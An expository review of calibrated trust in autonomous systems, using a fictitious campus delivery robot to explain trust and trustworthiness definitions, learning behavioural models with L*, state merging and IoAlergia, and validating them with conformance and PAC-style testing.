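# Calibrated trust in autonomous systems: learned behavioural models, measures of trustworthiness and human mental models

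## Trust, trustworthiness and calibration: the terms and a running example

Calibrated trust in an autonomous system is trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. Autonomous systems are machines or programs that act without continuous human control, such as delivery robots, driverless cars and drones. Their users have to decide how closely to watch them, and may trust them too much or too little. Lee and See (2004) give examples of both errors in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

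We can only say that someone trusts a system too much if we know how trustworthy the system is. This is often hard to establish, because rigorous analysis needs a precise description of what the system does and what it should do. Enkel, Jansen and colleagues write in *Model Learning for Improved Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems* that such descriptions are often missing or out of date. One alternative is to learn a model from the system's observed behaviour and use it to compute a measure of trustworthiness. It is still unclear how well this works, and whether the measure can be connected to what people believe about the system.

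### A delivery robot

The running example is a fictitious robot that carries parcels across a campus and has to cross junctions where people walk. Its controller, the software that decides when to move, takes in one reading at a time, "person" or "clear", and answers each with "stop" or "go". Until a person appears, it answers every "clear" with "go". After a "person" reading, the robot stops, stays stopped for the next two clear readings, and moves on the third. So the readings person, clear, clear, clear produce stop, stop, stop, go. Another "person" reading during the wait restarts the wait.

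The reading "clear" sometimes produces "stop" and sometimes "go", depending on what came before. A list that pairs each reading with one answer therefore cannot describe this controller.

The robot's log covers 1,100 crossings. At 1,000 of them the robot had a clear view of the junction, and 990 times it got across without entering anyone's safety zone, the space around a person that it must keep out of. At the other 100 something blocked the view, a parked van for instance, and it managed this only 80 times. The success rates are 99% and 80%. In everyday use 90% of crossings have a clear view. (A clear *view* and a "clear" *reading* are different things. With a van in the way, the sensor may report "clear" while someone stands behind the van.)

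### Trust and reliance

Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, define trust as an epistemic state of the user, the belief that the system will behave as expected in a scenario that carries some risk and uncertainty. A scenario is a described type of situation, such as crossing a junction with a blocked view. A claim that people trust the robot must therefore specify which people and which situation. For example, an operator who supervises the robot over a camera link may trust it at open junctions but not behind parked vans.

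Reliance is what the user does. The operator relies on the robot when she lets it cross without checking the camera or taking over. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust comes earlier in this chain than reliance, and other factors can prevent one from leading to the other. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

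Reliance without trust is common too. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, points to people who do not trust an app but accept its privacy policy because the service is too useful to refuse. An operator with eight robots on her screen may leave one unwatched at a blocked junction because she is busy, so it would be wrong to infer from her behaviour that she trusts it.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs but is not itself a belief, whereas Liebherr and colleagues define it as a belief. The second definition suits questions of calibration better, because a belief about how often the robot will behave as it should can be wrong by some amount, while it is hard to say what number a favourable attitude should equal. However, Liebherr and colleagues also report that users who do not understand how a system operates often fall back on emotional trust,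 a feeling of security, which their formal definition largely leaves out.

Both versions come from work on trust between people in organisations. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. They named three qualities that make the other party seem worth the risk: ability, benevolence, and integrity, which means keeping to principles the trusting person accepts. Lee and See matched these to categories that John Lee and Neville Moray had proposed for automation in 1992. Ability corresponds to *performance*, which is what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity corresponds to *process*, which is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence corresponds to *purpose*, which is why the designers built the automation and whether people use it as they intended.

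The delivery robot's log is evidence about its performance, and its rule about waiting for a third clear reading is part of its process. Lee and See observe that people infer process from performance, forming a view of a machine's mechanism by watching what it does. Learning a model from observed behaviour is a formal version of that inference.

### Trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Liebherr and colleagues define a system as trustworthy in a scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario. It is trustworthy overall when it does so in every scenario of its operational design domain, the full set of conditions it was designed for. A requirement is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The robot's requirement is to cross the junction without entering anyone's safety zone.

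Liebherr and colleagues call trustworthiness objective, even though the user sets the requirements. She decides what counts as good behaviour, but once she has, her opinion of the robot has no influence on whether it behaves well.

Different users can still reach different verdicts on the same machine. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owners want it to cover the floor, return to its dock and keep its camera footage private. They largely ignore electrical safety and audit trails, but certification agencies want evidence on both. Máté and colleagues also reviewed 128 works on trustworthiness and found agreement on broad themes such as dependability and transparency, but no mature taxonomy for autonomous systems with ways to measure its parts.

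Read literally, the definition allows only yes or no, so a robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 has not satisfied a requirement *never* to enter a safety zone. But the same paper's definition of calibrated trust refers to a "level" of trustworthiness, and trust itself comes in degrees. It is therefore more useful to measure the degree to which the system satisfies the requirement. For the robot, this is the chance that a crossing goes well, estimated from the log as about 99% with a clear view and about 80% with a blocked one. The second estimate is based on a tenth as many crossings.

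A user can turn the degree of trustworthiness back into a yes-or-no judgement by setting a threshold. If the operator requires 95%, the robot is trustworthy at clear junctions but not at blocked ones. It is therefore not trustworthy overall, even though nine in ten crossings are at clear junctions. The definition requires the robot to meet the threshold in every scenario, so a high average is not enough.

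Liebherr and colleagues point out that a system's degree of trustworthiness also changes over its life, because sensors age and repairs alter its behaviour. The log is therefore evidence about the robot as it was when it made those crossings.

### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

A user's trust in a system is calibrated for a given scenario when it matches the system's trustworthiness in that scenario. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust is trust below it. Lee and See, and some later work, call undertrust "distrust". They plot trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below. Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation when they should not, and undertrust can lead to disuse, in which they reject automation that would have helped them.

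Suppose the operator expects 90% of clear-view crossings and 88% of blocked-view crossings to go well. She then undertrusts the robot by 9 points when the view is clear and overtrusts it by 8 when the view is blocked. This assumes that someone has measured her trust as a percentage, which is a separate problem.

Her trust also has what Lee and See call poor resolution, because it differs by only 2 points between the scenarios while the robot's success rate differs by 19. They also define specificity, the extent to which trust attaches to particular functions and moments instead of to the machine as a whole. An operator who applies one overall figure, say 97%, cannot have calibrated trust at both sorts of junction, even if the figure is an accurate average.

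Liebherr and colleagues set a much stricter standard for calling trust in a system calibrated without qualification. Trust must match the system's trustworthiness for all users and all scenarios, which probably no system in public use achieves. Researchers also disagree on what the term means. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) describes trust calibration as a "heterogeneously defined and measured concept", and the word "matches" needs a more careful explanation than the definition gives.

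### Whether people can trust a machine at all

Some philosophers think that all this misuses the word "trust". Devitt illustrates the traditional view with a shelf. People rely on a shelf to hold books, but it has no attitude towards what it does, so it seems strange to say that anyone trusts it.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) distinguishes three accounts of trust. On all three, when A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent, and is vulnerable if B fails. The affective account adds that A expects B to act from goodwill towards A. The normative account adds instead that A expects B to act from a commitment to what B ought to do. On both of these accounts, A may feel betrayed if B fails. The rational account leaves out motive and betrayal and treats trust as a prediction.

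AI systems can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. But they have no emotions and nobody can hold them responsible for what they do, so Ryan concludes that the affective and normative accounts exclude them. He argues that the remaining account, the rational one, describes reliance rather than trust, because it involves predicting behaviour without considering motive. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about AI systems that help with medical decisions.

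Ryan criticises the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, which called in its 2019 guidelines for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the organisations behind it. He accepts asking it of the organisations, but he worries that talk of trusting the technology encourages people to see machines as human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had taken the softer position that machines can attract "quasi trust" because they appear to people as something like social others. Ryan answers that this is just misplaced trust.

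Several philosophers have defended the idea of trustworthy AI. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, argues that the objection to the idea depends on a premise from the older literature on trust, that a trustee must be human. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend their own account of trustworthy AI against four commentators. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, also defend the idea, but grant that a purely epistemic account of trust can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from AI that is merely reliable.

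That concession applies to the definitions above, because treating trust as a belief is a purely epistemic account, close to the one Ryan calls rational. He would say that a study of calibration measures expectations of reliability. For most purposes one can agree, since the operator's 88% is 8 points too high whether she calls it trust or expectation. The definition of trustworthiness by requirements covers somewhat more than reliability in the narrow sense, since a user may require privacy or intelligible explanations as well as safe crossings.

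The point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. A percentage does not show whether the operator imagines that the robot cares about pedestrians, or whom she would blame after an accident. Devitt suggests that integrity (motives, honesty, character) may be a quality to expect of the engineers, designers and companies, and perhaps not of the system. Máté and colleagues likewise hold that a system cannot intend good or be honest in the way that people can. They would assess benevolence by the designers' intent, roughly as Lee and See had already done under "purpose". It seems sensible to assess these qualities in the people behind the system. Ryan's "reliance" includes an expectation, whereas reliance as defined earlier is behaviour only.

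### Three things called a model

The word "model" causes at least as much confusion, because psychologists, computer scientists and researchers in human-computer interaction each use it for something different.

A learned behavioural model is a state machine or probabilistic model that engineers infer from a system's inputs and outputs. In the running example, it describes the robot. From enough sequences like "person, clear, clear, clear", a learning algorithm could build a small state machine that tracks how recently someone appeared. Engineers could also use the log to estimate how likely a crossing is to go wrong in each scenario.

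A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which she uses to predict what it will do. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust in automation in which the first stage is an accurate mental model, before any judgement of how well the system does its job. A pedestrian might think the robot moves off as soon as the way is clear. She steps aside, the robot waits for two more readings, as its rule requires, and she wrongly concludes that it is faulty. Liebherr and colleagues expect trust to fall when a system reacts in a way its user did not expect, so a wrong mental model can cause undertrust in a robot that works.

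Finally, the system may hold a model of the user's trust, a running estimate of how much the user trusts it. Liebherr and colleagues want systems to measure trust so that they can explain themselves more to a wary user and less to a confident one. The estimate can also be wrong. In their example, a system overestimates its user's trust and so fails to meet her expectations. Confusingly, they call this estimate the system's "mental model of the user".

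An error in one of these models need not show up in the others. For example, engineers may have learned a perfect model of the robot's controller even though the pedestrian misunderstands the robot and the robot misjudges her.

### The Dagstuhl seminar

People who study these different models met from 3 to 8 December 2023 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre in Germany that hosts week-long meetings on computer science. Ellen Enkel, Nils Jansen, Mohammad Reza Mousavi and Kristin Yvonne Rozier organised the meeting, Seminar 23492 on model learning and trustworthiness in autonomous systems. Its 27 participants included specialists in automata learning (inferring state machines from behaviour), software testing, robotics, psychology and technology acceptance.

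Enkel and colleagues state three "grand challenges" in their report:

1. to understand and analyse the dynamic relationship between trustworthiness and trust;
2. to understand mental models and their connection with trust;
3. to find rigorous, model-based measures of trustworthiness and calibrated trust.

Four working groups formed during the week: one on the validation of learned models, one on mental models and trust, one on a research agenda for automata learning, and one on the interaction of trust with trustworthiness. The definitions by Liebherr and colleagues came from the last group. Their paper also surveys existing metrics, from questionnaires to reaction times, but it does not compute a measure of trustworthiness from a learned model. On the third challenge, they write that trustworthiness can have a formal basis if someone first formalises the behaviour that users expect in each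 scenario. The precision of any measurement then depends on how detailed that specification is.

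## Learning a model from a system's behaviour

Engineers who have a system but no description of it can learn a model in one of two ways. In active learning, an algorithm chooses inputs, feeds them to the system and builds a state machine from the outputs. In passive learning, the algorithm works from recordings of the system's past behaviour. *A Research Agenda for Active Automata Learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi et al., 2026) dates the start of research on such algorithms to the 1970s.

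Neither method needs the system's source code. For the delivery robot, the aim is to learn a Mealy machine, a finite state machine whose output depends on its current state and the input. The state is whatever the controller retains from earlier readings. An engineer can observe the readings and the outputs, but she cannot observe the states and does not know how many there are.

### Active learning with L*

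The classic active learning algorithm is L*, from Dana Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It learns regular languages, which are sets of sequences that some finite state machine recognises. Angluin proved that L* can identify any regular language exactly if it can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, it asks whether a given sequence belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, receives a sequence that the machine misclassifies.

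For Mealy machines, L* uses output queries instead of membership queries. In each query, it resets the system, feeds it a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. It keeps the results in an *observation table*, where each row stands for a sequence of inputs and each column for a possible continuation. Each cell holds the system's output for the column's continuation after the row's inputs. If two rows have the same contents, L* provisionally treats their input sequences as leading to the same state.

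On the robot, L* starts with one row, for no readings, and two columns, "person" and "clear". The robot answers "stop" to "person" and "go" to "clear". L* then tries each reading once. After "clear", the robot responds as it did at the start. After "person", it answers both readings with "stop", and no existing state has that row. A table is *closed* when every reading leads from a known state to a known state. This table is not closed, so L* adds "person" as a second state and tests what follows it.

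| Readings so far | Next reading "person" | Next reading "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| none | stop | go |
| clear | stop | go |
| person | stop | stop |
| person, person | stop | stop |
| person, clear | stop | stop |

The table is now closed, and L* builds a hypothesis with one state for each of the two distinct rows, "moving" and "stopped". A "person" reading takes the robot from "moving" to "stopped", and either reading then leaves it in "stopped". If this hypothesis were right, the robot would never move again after meeting one pedestrian.

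The mistake comes from looking only one reading ahead. A robot that has just stopped and one that has had one clear reading since stopping will both respond "stop" to the next reading, whatever it is. Their responses differ only on the second clear reading from there.

L* next makes an equivalence query, and the sequence person, clear, clear, clear refutes the hypothesis. The two-state machine predicts four stops, but the robot produces stop, stop, stop, go. (Nobody can answer an equivalence query directly for a real robot, so engineers approximate it by testing.)

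L* adds every beginning of this counterexample to the table as a row, which exposes a contradiction. The rows for "person" and "person, clear" are identical, so they should be the same state. But one more clear reading leads from the first to a row that reads stop, stop, and from the second to a row that reads stop, go. L* resolves this by adding a third column, "clear, clear". After "person" this continuation produces stop, stop, and after "person, clear" it produces stop, go. The table now has three distinct rows, and the new hypothesis is correct:

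| State | On "person" | On "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | stop; becomes Just stopped | go; stays Ready |
| Just stopped | stop; stays Just stopped | stop; becomes One clear seen |
| One clear seen | stop; becomes Just stopped | stop; becomes Ready |

L* puts a robot that is still standing after two clear readings in the same state as a moving one, because the controller will respond identically to any further readings. The model therefore has no fourth state for the standing robot. A state in a learned model summarises future behaviour, and need not match a distinction a bystander would make, such as the obvious one between a standing robot and a moving one.

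L* always finishes if the system is a finite state machine and the equivalence queries get correct answers. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, which can never have more states than the smallest correct machine.

The method has worked on real software. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) lists learned models of bank cards, biometric passports and internet protocols such as TCP and SSH. Like the robot's controller as described here, these systems take discrete inputs and respond the same way each time.

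### Passive learning from logs

Active learning requires a system that engineers can reset and test as they please. Someone would have to step in front of a physical robot to produce each "person" reading. A log of past runs is often easier to get.

The main passive technique is *state merging*. Von Berg and Aichernig's *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) adds a general version of it to AALpy, an open-source Python library that had previously concentrated on active learning. The algorithm first arranges the recorded runs as a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the log holds one run of the robot, with the readings clear, clear, person, clear, clear, clear and the answers go, go, stop, stop, stop, go. The tree is then a chain of seven nodes, one for the start and one after each reading. It describes the log exactly and allows no other behaviour.

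The algorithm then generalises by merging nodes. It rejects a merge if the resulting state would give two different outputs to the same input. Merging two nodes also forces it to merge the nodes they lead to, so a conflict may appear several steps later. On the robot's log it goes as follows:

1. The first three nodes merge into one state, which answers "clear" with "go".
2. The node after "person" answers "clear" with "stop", so it has to be a separate state.
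3. The next node also answers "clear" with "stop", so it looks like the previous one. But merging those two would pull in the node after them, which answers "clear" with "go". The algorithm rejects the merge and keeps a third state.
4. The last two nodes merge with the first state.

The algorithm produces the same three-state machine that L* found, but with some transitions missing. Nobody walked in front of the robot while it was waiting, so the model has no transition for "person" in either waiting state. If the log had ended one reading earlier, the conflict in step 3 would not have arisen, and the algorithm would have produced the model in which the robot never moves again. Passive learning has no equivalence query to correct such a mistake.

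With longer logs there are many possible merges, and their order matters. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine consistent with a set of observations is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that remains fast on large logs. Practical algorithms take shortcuts. RPNI, a standard one, accepts the first merge that causes no conflict. Another, EDSM, scores each possible merge by how much of the data supports it and picks the one with the highest score.

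Logs from real systems also lose events. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, summarised by Enkel and colleagues, Fatemeh Ghassemi described learned automata as precise but too sensitive to the order of events to tolerate noise or gaps. For example, if a log drops one clear reading from the robot's wait, the robot appears to move on the second clear reading in that run. No deterministic machine can fit both that run and the others, in which the robot is still standing there after the second clear reading.

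### Systems that behave randomly

The robot's readings do not determine whether a crossing will go well. When a system or its surroundings behave randomly, engineers learn a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. Bernhard Aichernig, who leads work on AALpy at Graz University of Technology, told the Dagstuhl seminar that such stochastic models are necessary to capture autonomous systems' policies, the rules by which they choose actions.

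The learning algorithm counts how often each transition occurs and divides by the total. If the system was in state *q* and received input *i*, the estimated probability of output *o* is

count(q, i, o) ÷ sum of count(q, i, o′) over all outputs o′.

For the delivery robot, this again gives success rates of 99% and 80%. The log also determines how common each type of junction is in the model. Clear views make up 91% of the logged crossings, compared with 90% in everyday use. This gap is harmless here, but it would matter if engineers had collected the log mostly on quiet routes.

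The algorithm also has to find the states, which is harder than counting. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) uses IoAlergia, which extends state merging to MDPs. IoAlergia builds the same sort of tree, with a count on each branch, and merges two nodes when there is no statistically significant difference in what follows them.

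This test can erase exactly the difference an operator needs to know about. Suppose the log records the robot's route but not its view, and all the blocked junctions are on the northern route. The tree then has two nodes labelled "at the junction", one with 990 successes in 1,000 and the other with 80 in 100. IoAlergia's usual test, which comes from a general inequality called the Hoeffding bound, merges them if their success rates differ by less than

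(1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) × √(½ ln(2/ε)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits to the two nodes, and a smaller ε demands stronger evidence for keeping them apart. Tappler and colleagues set ε to 0.005. With that value the threshold is 0.23, and the robot's two rates differ by only 0.19. The algorithm merges the nodes, and the model has one sort of junction, where 97% of crossings go well.

With about 165 blocked crossings at the same success rate, the nodes would have stayed separate. A sharper test would also have kept them separate, because the Hoeffding bound is loose when rates are close to 100%. An ordinary comparison of two proportions would easily distinguish 99% from 80%. Von Berg and Aichernig's version of AALpy lets users supply their own test, so they can avoid this problem if they know to look for it.

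### Continuous states and neural controllers

The robot's two readings are a simplification. Real sensors measure positions, speeds and distances as continuous numbers, and the same combination hardly ever occurs twice. A tree built from such data has almost no shared branches, so there is almost nothing to merge.

Many controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. These networks have no explicit list of states to read off, but engineers can treat them as black boxes, like any other system. Von Berg and Aichernig mention reinforcement learning and neural networks among the areas where people have already used AALpy.

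Tappler and colleagues' method, called CASTLE, handles continuous data by simplifying it before any automata learning takes place. It starts from 2,500 recorded episodes in which a trained neural agent attempts a task, and then proceeds in four steps:

1. *Dimensionality reduction.* It replaces the numbers that describe each moment with a smaller set. One version does this automatically, by looking for the combinations of numbers that best predict which action the agent took. In the other, a person who knows the task picks the features.
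2. *Clustering.* It sorts the simplified moments into between 128 and 512 groups of similar ones, and from then on records only the group.
3. *Automata learning.* IoAlergia learns an MDP from the resulting sequences of groups and actions. It can split one group into several states if the same group has different futures depending on what came before.
4. *Refinement.* A program computes the policy most likely to succeed according to the model, tries it on the real task, adds the new episodes to the data and learns the model again. This repeats 15 or 25 times.

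The result is a model of the task's environment as the agent encounters it, for example the physics of a lander. Tappler and colleagues tested CASTLE on four standard control problems. LunarLander requires landing a spacecraft in a landing area, Acrobot requires swinging a two-link pendulum up to a given height, CartPole requires balancing a pole on a cart, and Mountain Car requires driving a car up a steep hill within 200 steps. The last column gives the share of attempts in which a policy computed from the learned model achieved the goal.

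| Task | How the data were reduced | States in the model | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | by hand | 1,122 | 81% |
| LunarLander | automatically | 1,100 | 35% |
| Acrobot | by hand | 472 | 42% within 100 steps, 82% within 130 |
| Acrobot | automatically | 482 | 4% within 100 steps, 35% within 130 |
| CartPole | no reduction | 213 | 88% |
| Mountain Car | no reduction | 363 | 42% |

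Without abstraction, the models would have had between 210,000 and 560,000 states, one for each recorded moment. On LunarLander, the policy from the better model earned more reward than two of the three neural agents used for comparison. The 42% figure for Mountain Car is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes the task as easily completed and reports that the average attempt took 136 of the 200 allowed steps.

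These success rates are indirect evidence about the models' accuracy. A policy can land the spacecraft even if the model's probabilities are somewhat wrong, provided the model ranks the available actions in roughly the right order. A measure of trustworthiness requires accurate probabilities, but the experiments did not test whether the model's probabilities were accurate. Tappler and colleagues also leave to future work the use of such models to evaluate trained agents, which matters most for trust.

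### What the choice of abstraction leaves out

The two LunarLander models came from the same number of episodes and clusters and are almost the same size. They differed mainly in who or what chose the features, but the success rate was 81% with one and 35% with the other. The number of clusters also matters, since fewer clusters gave worse policies on CartPole and Mountain Car. An observer has no neutral setting to use by default. Tappler and colleagues started with a rule of thumb for the number of clusters and then adjusted it by how complex each task seemed.

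Losing information is more worrying when the model still looks good than when its performance drops, because poor performance at least gives a warning. The automatic reduction in CASTLE keeps the information that predicts the agent's *actions*. In the delivery robot example, a van that hides a pedestrian from the sensor does not change what the robot does, so this criterion gives no reason to keep the van in the data. Yet whether the van is there determines whether the success rate is 99% or 80%. An abstraction built around what a system responds to will tend to omit the things the system wrongly ignores, which are often the causes of its failures.

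The three-state machine has the same limitation. It models exactly how the controller responds to readings, but it does not include safety zones, so it cannot show how often the robot enters one. A model is useful for measuring trustworthiness only if it includes the events in the user's requirement and the conditions that make them more or less likely. Someone therefore has to choose the requirement before choosing the abstraction. CASTLE allows this, since its users can label situations they know to be dangerous.

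A coarse abstraction also changes what the probabilities mean. If the log does not record the view, success at a junction looks like chance, with a probability of 97%. Part of that apparent chance is missing information, because someone at the junction could see the van and make a better prediction. The operator watching through the robot's camera may see it too, so her expectation could differ from the model's figure because she has information that is not in the model.

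### Scale and compositional learning

Abstraction reduces the number of states, but even discrete systems can have too many. Henry and colleagues report that state-of-the-art algorithms cannot handle more than a few hundred input and output symbols. L* also makes more queries as the number of states grows, and when a system has several parts, their state counts can multiply. If the robot's drive controller has 3 states, its parcel lock 4 and its battery monitor 5, the whole robot can have up to 60 states, although its parts have only 12 in total.

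Optional features multiply the work in a similar way. Sophie Fortz pointed out at the Dagstuhl seminar that 33 on/off options give a system more variants than there are people on Earth. She adapted L* to help learn a single model that covers a family of variants and shows which options enable which behaviour.

*Compositional learning* tries to learn the parts separately, so that the amount of work is closer to 12 than to 60. In *Compositional Automata Learning of Synchronous Systems*, Neele and Sammartino (2023) run one learning algorithm per component, although they can query only the system as a whole. The algorithms work independently most of the time and combine their results when they propose a hypothesis. In his summary for the Dagstuhl report, Sammartino says the method needs up to six orders of magnitude fewer membership queries than ordinary L* and up to ten times fewer equivalence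 queries. These are best cases, and the method requires knowing in advance what the components are and which actions each takes part in.

Henry and colleagues, including Neele and Sammartino, removed that requirement. Their tool, CoalA, starts by assuming that all actions are independent of each other. Suppose the robot's lid can open only after a "stop". CoalA first considers "open" by itself, and because the lid can't open at the start, the first model has a lid that never opens. A counterexample, "stop" followed by "open", then shows that the two actions are connected, so CoalA puts them in one component and learns that component again. Actions that never affect each other can stay in separate components.

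CoalA and L* were compared on more than 630 systems. On the largest realistic model, a producer-consumer system with 30,344 states, L* needed 222,567,729 membership queries and CoalA needed 2,454. If each query took one second on a physical machine, the queries would take about seven years with L* and about 41 minutes with CoalA. CoalA's own calculations can be slower. On a smaller model of 690 states they took 225 seconds, compared with 3 for L*, so CoalA's advantage depends on queries being slow, as they are for anything that has to be tested physically.

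The gains depend on the system having parts that run side by side. On 328 models that mostly did one thing after another, CoalA tended to need more equivalence queries than L*. None of the tests involved a robot, and all of them used models that the researchers already had, with a program giving perfect answers, so they measure how much work learning takes under ideal conditions.

Other recent work addresses variants of the problem. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration* (2025) considers engineers who assemble a product from other companies' components and can query each one directly. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) extends compositional learning to systems with timing. The University of Twente's *Paper accepted at CAV'26* (2026) announces an algorithm by Jasper Laumen, Leonne Snel and Frits Vaandrager that looks for the smallest machine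 separating two sets of sequences. The machine may classify sequences outside both sets either way. This could suit questions of trust, where the two sets might be behaviour a user requires and behaviour she forbids. On random and industrial benchmarks, the algorithm did significantly better than earlier ones for the same task.

Another limitation of CoalA is its assumption that the equivalence query returns the *shortest* counterexample whenever a hypothesis is wrong. The researchers rely on this to guarantee that CoalA eventually corrects its intermediate mistakes, but engineers testing a real robot may find a longer counterexample first, or none at all even though the model is wrong.

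## Checking that a learned model is right

The Dagstuhl working group on validation writes that before using a model, engineers must validate it against the system's real behaviour, against what people expect of the system, or against both. Enkel and colleagues include the group's abstract in their report.

When a system doesn't match a model, the kind of model determines which one is wrong. Rushby (2022), in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception*, borrows the computer scientist Edward Lee's distinction between the descriptive models of science, which describe how the world is, and the prescriptive models of engineering, which specify how it should be. A learned model of the delivery robot is descriptive, so it is wrong if the robot behaves differently. But if the robot enters a safety zone, the robot is wrong, because the requirement to stay out is prescriptive.

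A learned model can be accurate and still fail a safety check. In *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019) examined a cruise controller learned from recordings of human drivers. The controller was accurate, but when they translated it into a form that a verification program could analyse, they found that it was not collision-free. They then added a safety state based on headway, the time gap to the car in front, and proved that the new controller was safe.

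A learned model should be compared with the system before it is used to verify requirements, because a result on the model applies to the system only if the two behave alike. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) follows this order in evaluating MELA, a method that learns state machines for physical systems under software control. The researchers first measure how well the learned machines conform to the systems. They then verify requirements on the machines and compare the results with domain knowledge. Finally, they explore behaviour that the requirements don't cover and ask domain experts about it.

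That last step is useful because requirements are never complete. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama et al., 2022) points out that all verification techniques need someone to state a specification, and *Continuous Engineering of Embedded Systems* (Steffen and Margaria) describes customers' requirements as partial by nature. The robot's requirement covers safety zones but not how long the robot may block a path after a pedestrian has left. The learned model shows that the robot waits for two clear readings, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

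### Testing in place of the equivalence query

Engineers approximate L*'s equivalence queries with conformance testing. They run the same input sequences on the system and the model, and any difference in the outputs is a counterexample for the learning algorithm. If no test reveals a difference, they accept the model. A report from Quasimodo, a European research project on embedded systems, equates the precision of a learned model with the completeness of this testing.

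The W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978, can prove a hypothesis correct with a finite set of tests. The proof depends on an assumption that the system has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis. Each test has three parts:

1. a sequence that brings the hypothesis to one of its states, so that the tests cover every state;
2. a sequence of up to *k* + 1 further inputs, so that the tests cover every such sequence;
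3. a sequence from a set W, chosen so that any two states of the hypothesis respond differently to at least one member of W.

For the robot's three-state model, W needs only the sequence "clear, clear". This produces "go, go" from Ready, "stop, go" from One clear seen, and "stop, stop" from Just stopped. With *k* = 0, the tests combine three states, three middle sequences (nothing, "person" and "clear") and one ending, so there are at most nine tests.

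Suppose the real controller has a fault that makes it answer "go" on the sixth "person" reading in a row and return to its starting state. The smallest machine with this fault has seven states, four more than the model. With *k* = 3, the W-method generates up to 93 tests, but none contains six "person" readings in a row, so the faulty controller passes. With *k* = 4, it generates up to 189 tests, which expose the fault.

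The number of tests grows exponentially with *k*. For the robot, it roughly doubles with each extra state and reaches about 12.6 million at *k* = 20. If the controller took ten different readings instead of two, even *k* = 4 would need up to 333,333 tests. Engineers who have only observed a system from outside also cannot know the right *k*. They can choose a generous value and run more tests, but the proof still depends on a guess.

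Engineers can use the requirements to choose which sequences to try first. In black box checking, a method by Doron Peled and colleagues, a program checks each hypothesis against the requirements before the general testing begins. If it finds a violation, engineers run the violating sequence on the real system. For example, the two-state hypothesis from the L* example, in which the robot never moves again after meeting a pedestrian, would violate a requirement that the robot move by the third clear reading. The violating sequence is person, clear, clear, clear. The real robot moves when given this sequence, so the hypothesis is wrong and L* can use the sequence as a counterexample. If the real robot had stayed still, the engineers would have found a real fault.

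### Random tests and PAC guarantees

Engineers can also draw test sequences at random. This can give a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, though it never proves that a model is correct. The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the model's error is at most ε. The error is the probability that a random test would reveal a difference between the model and the system.

If the error is more than ε, each test has a probability below 1 − ε of missing it. The probability that *n* independent tests all miss it is then less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). But L* may propose many hypotheses before it finishes, and each equivalence query is another chance to accept a bad one. Angluin's 1987 paper deals with this by allowing the *i*-th query a failure probability of only δ/2^i, because these allowances add up to no more than δ. Solving for *n* gives the number of tests for the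 *i*-th query:

n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 369 tests and the second needs 439. These numbers don't depend on how many states the system has, so there is no need to guess *k*.

However, ε measures error under the distribution that generated the tests. Suppose each test of the robot consists of ten random readings. If "person" and "clear" are equally likely, 4.7% of tests contain six "person" readings in a row, and 369 tests will almost certainly reveal the fault. If each reading has only a one in ten chance of being "person", about one test in 217,000 contains such a run, and 369 tests have only a 0.2% chance of revealing the fault. Under this second distribution, the flawed model is approximately correct, with an error far below 1%.

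On a real campus, people often cross in groups, so six "person" readings in a row are much more common than in this calculation, and they occur when "go" would be most dangerous. The guarantee covers only how often the model is wrong, not how much harm an error could do.

Drawing tests from recorded operation helps with the first problem because the tests then resemble ordinary use. Engineers also need tests that deliberately produce rare dangers. The two kinds of test work well together, provided nobody applies the PAC figure from ordinary use to the rare cases. Neither kind helps with a system that acts differently when tested.

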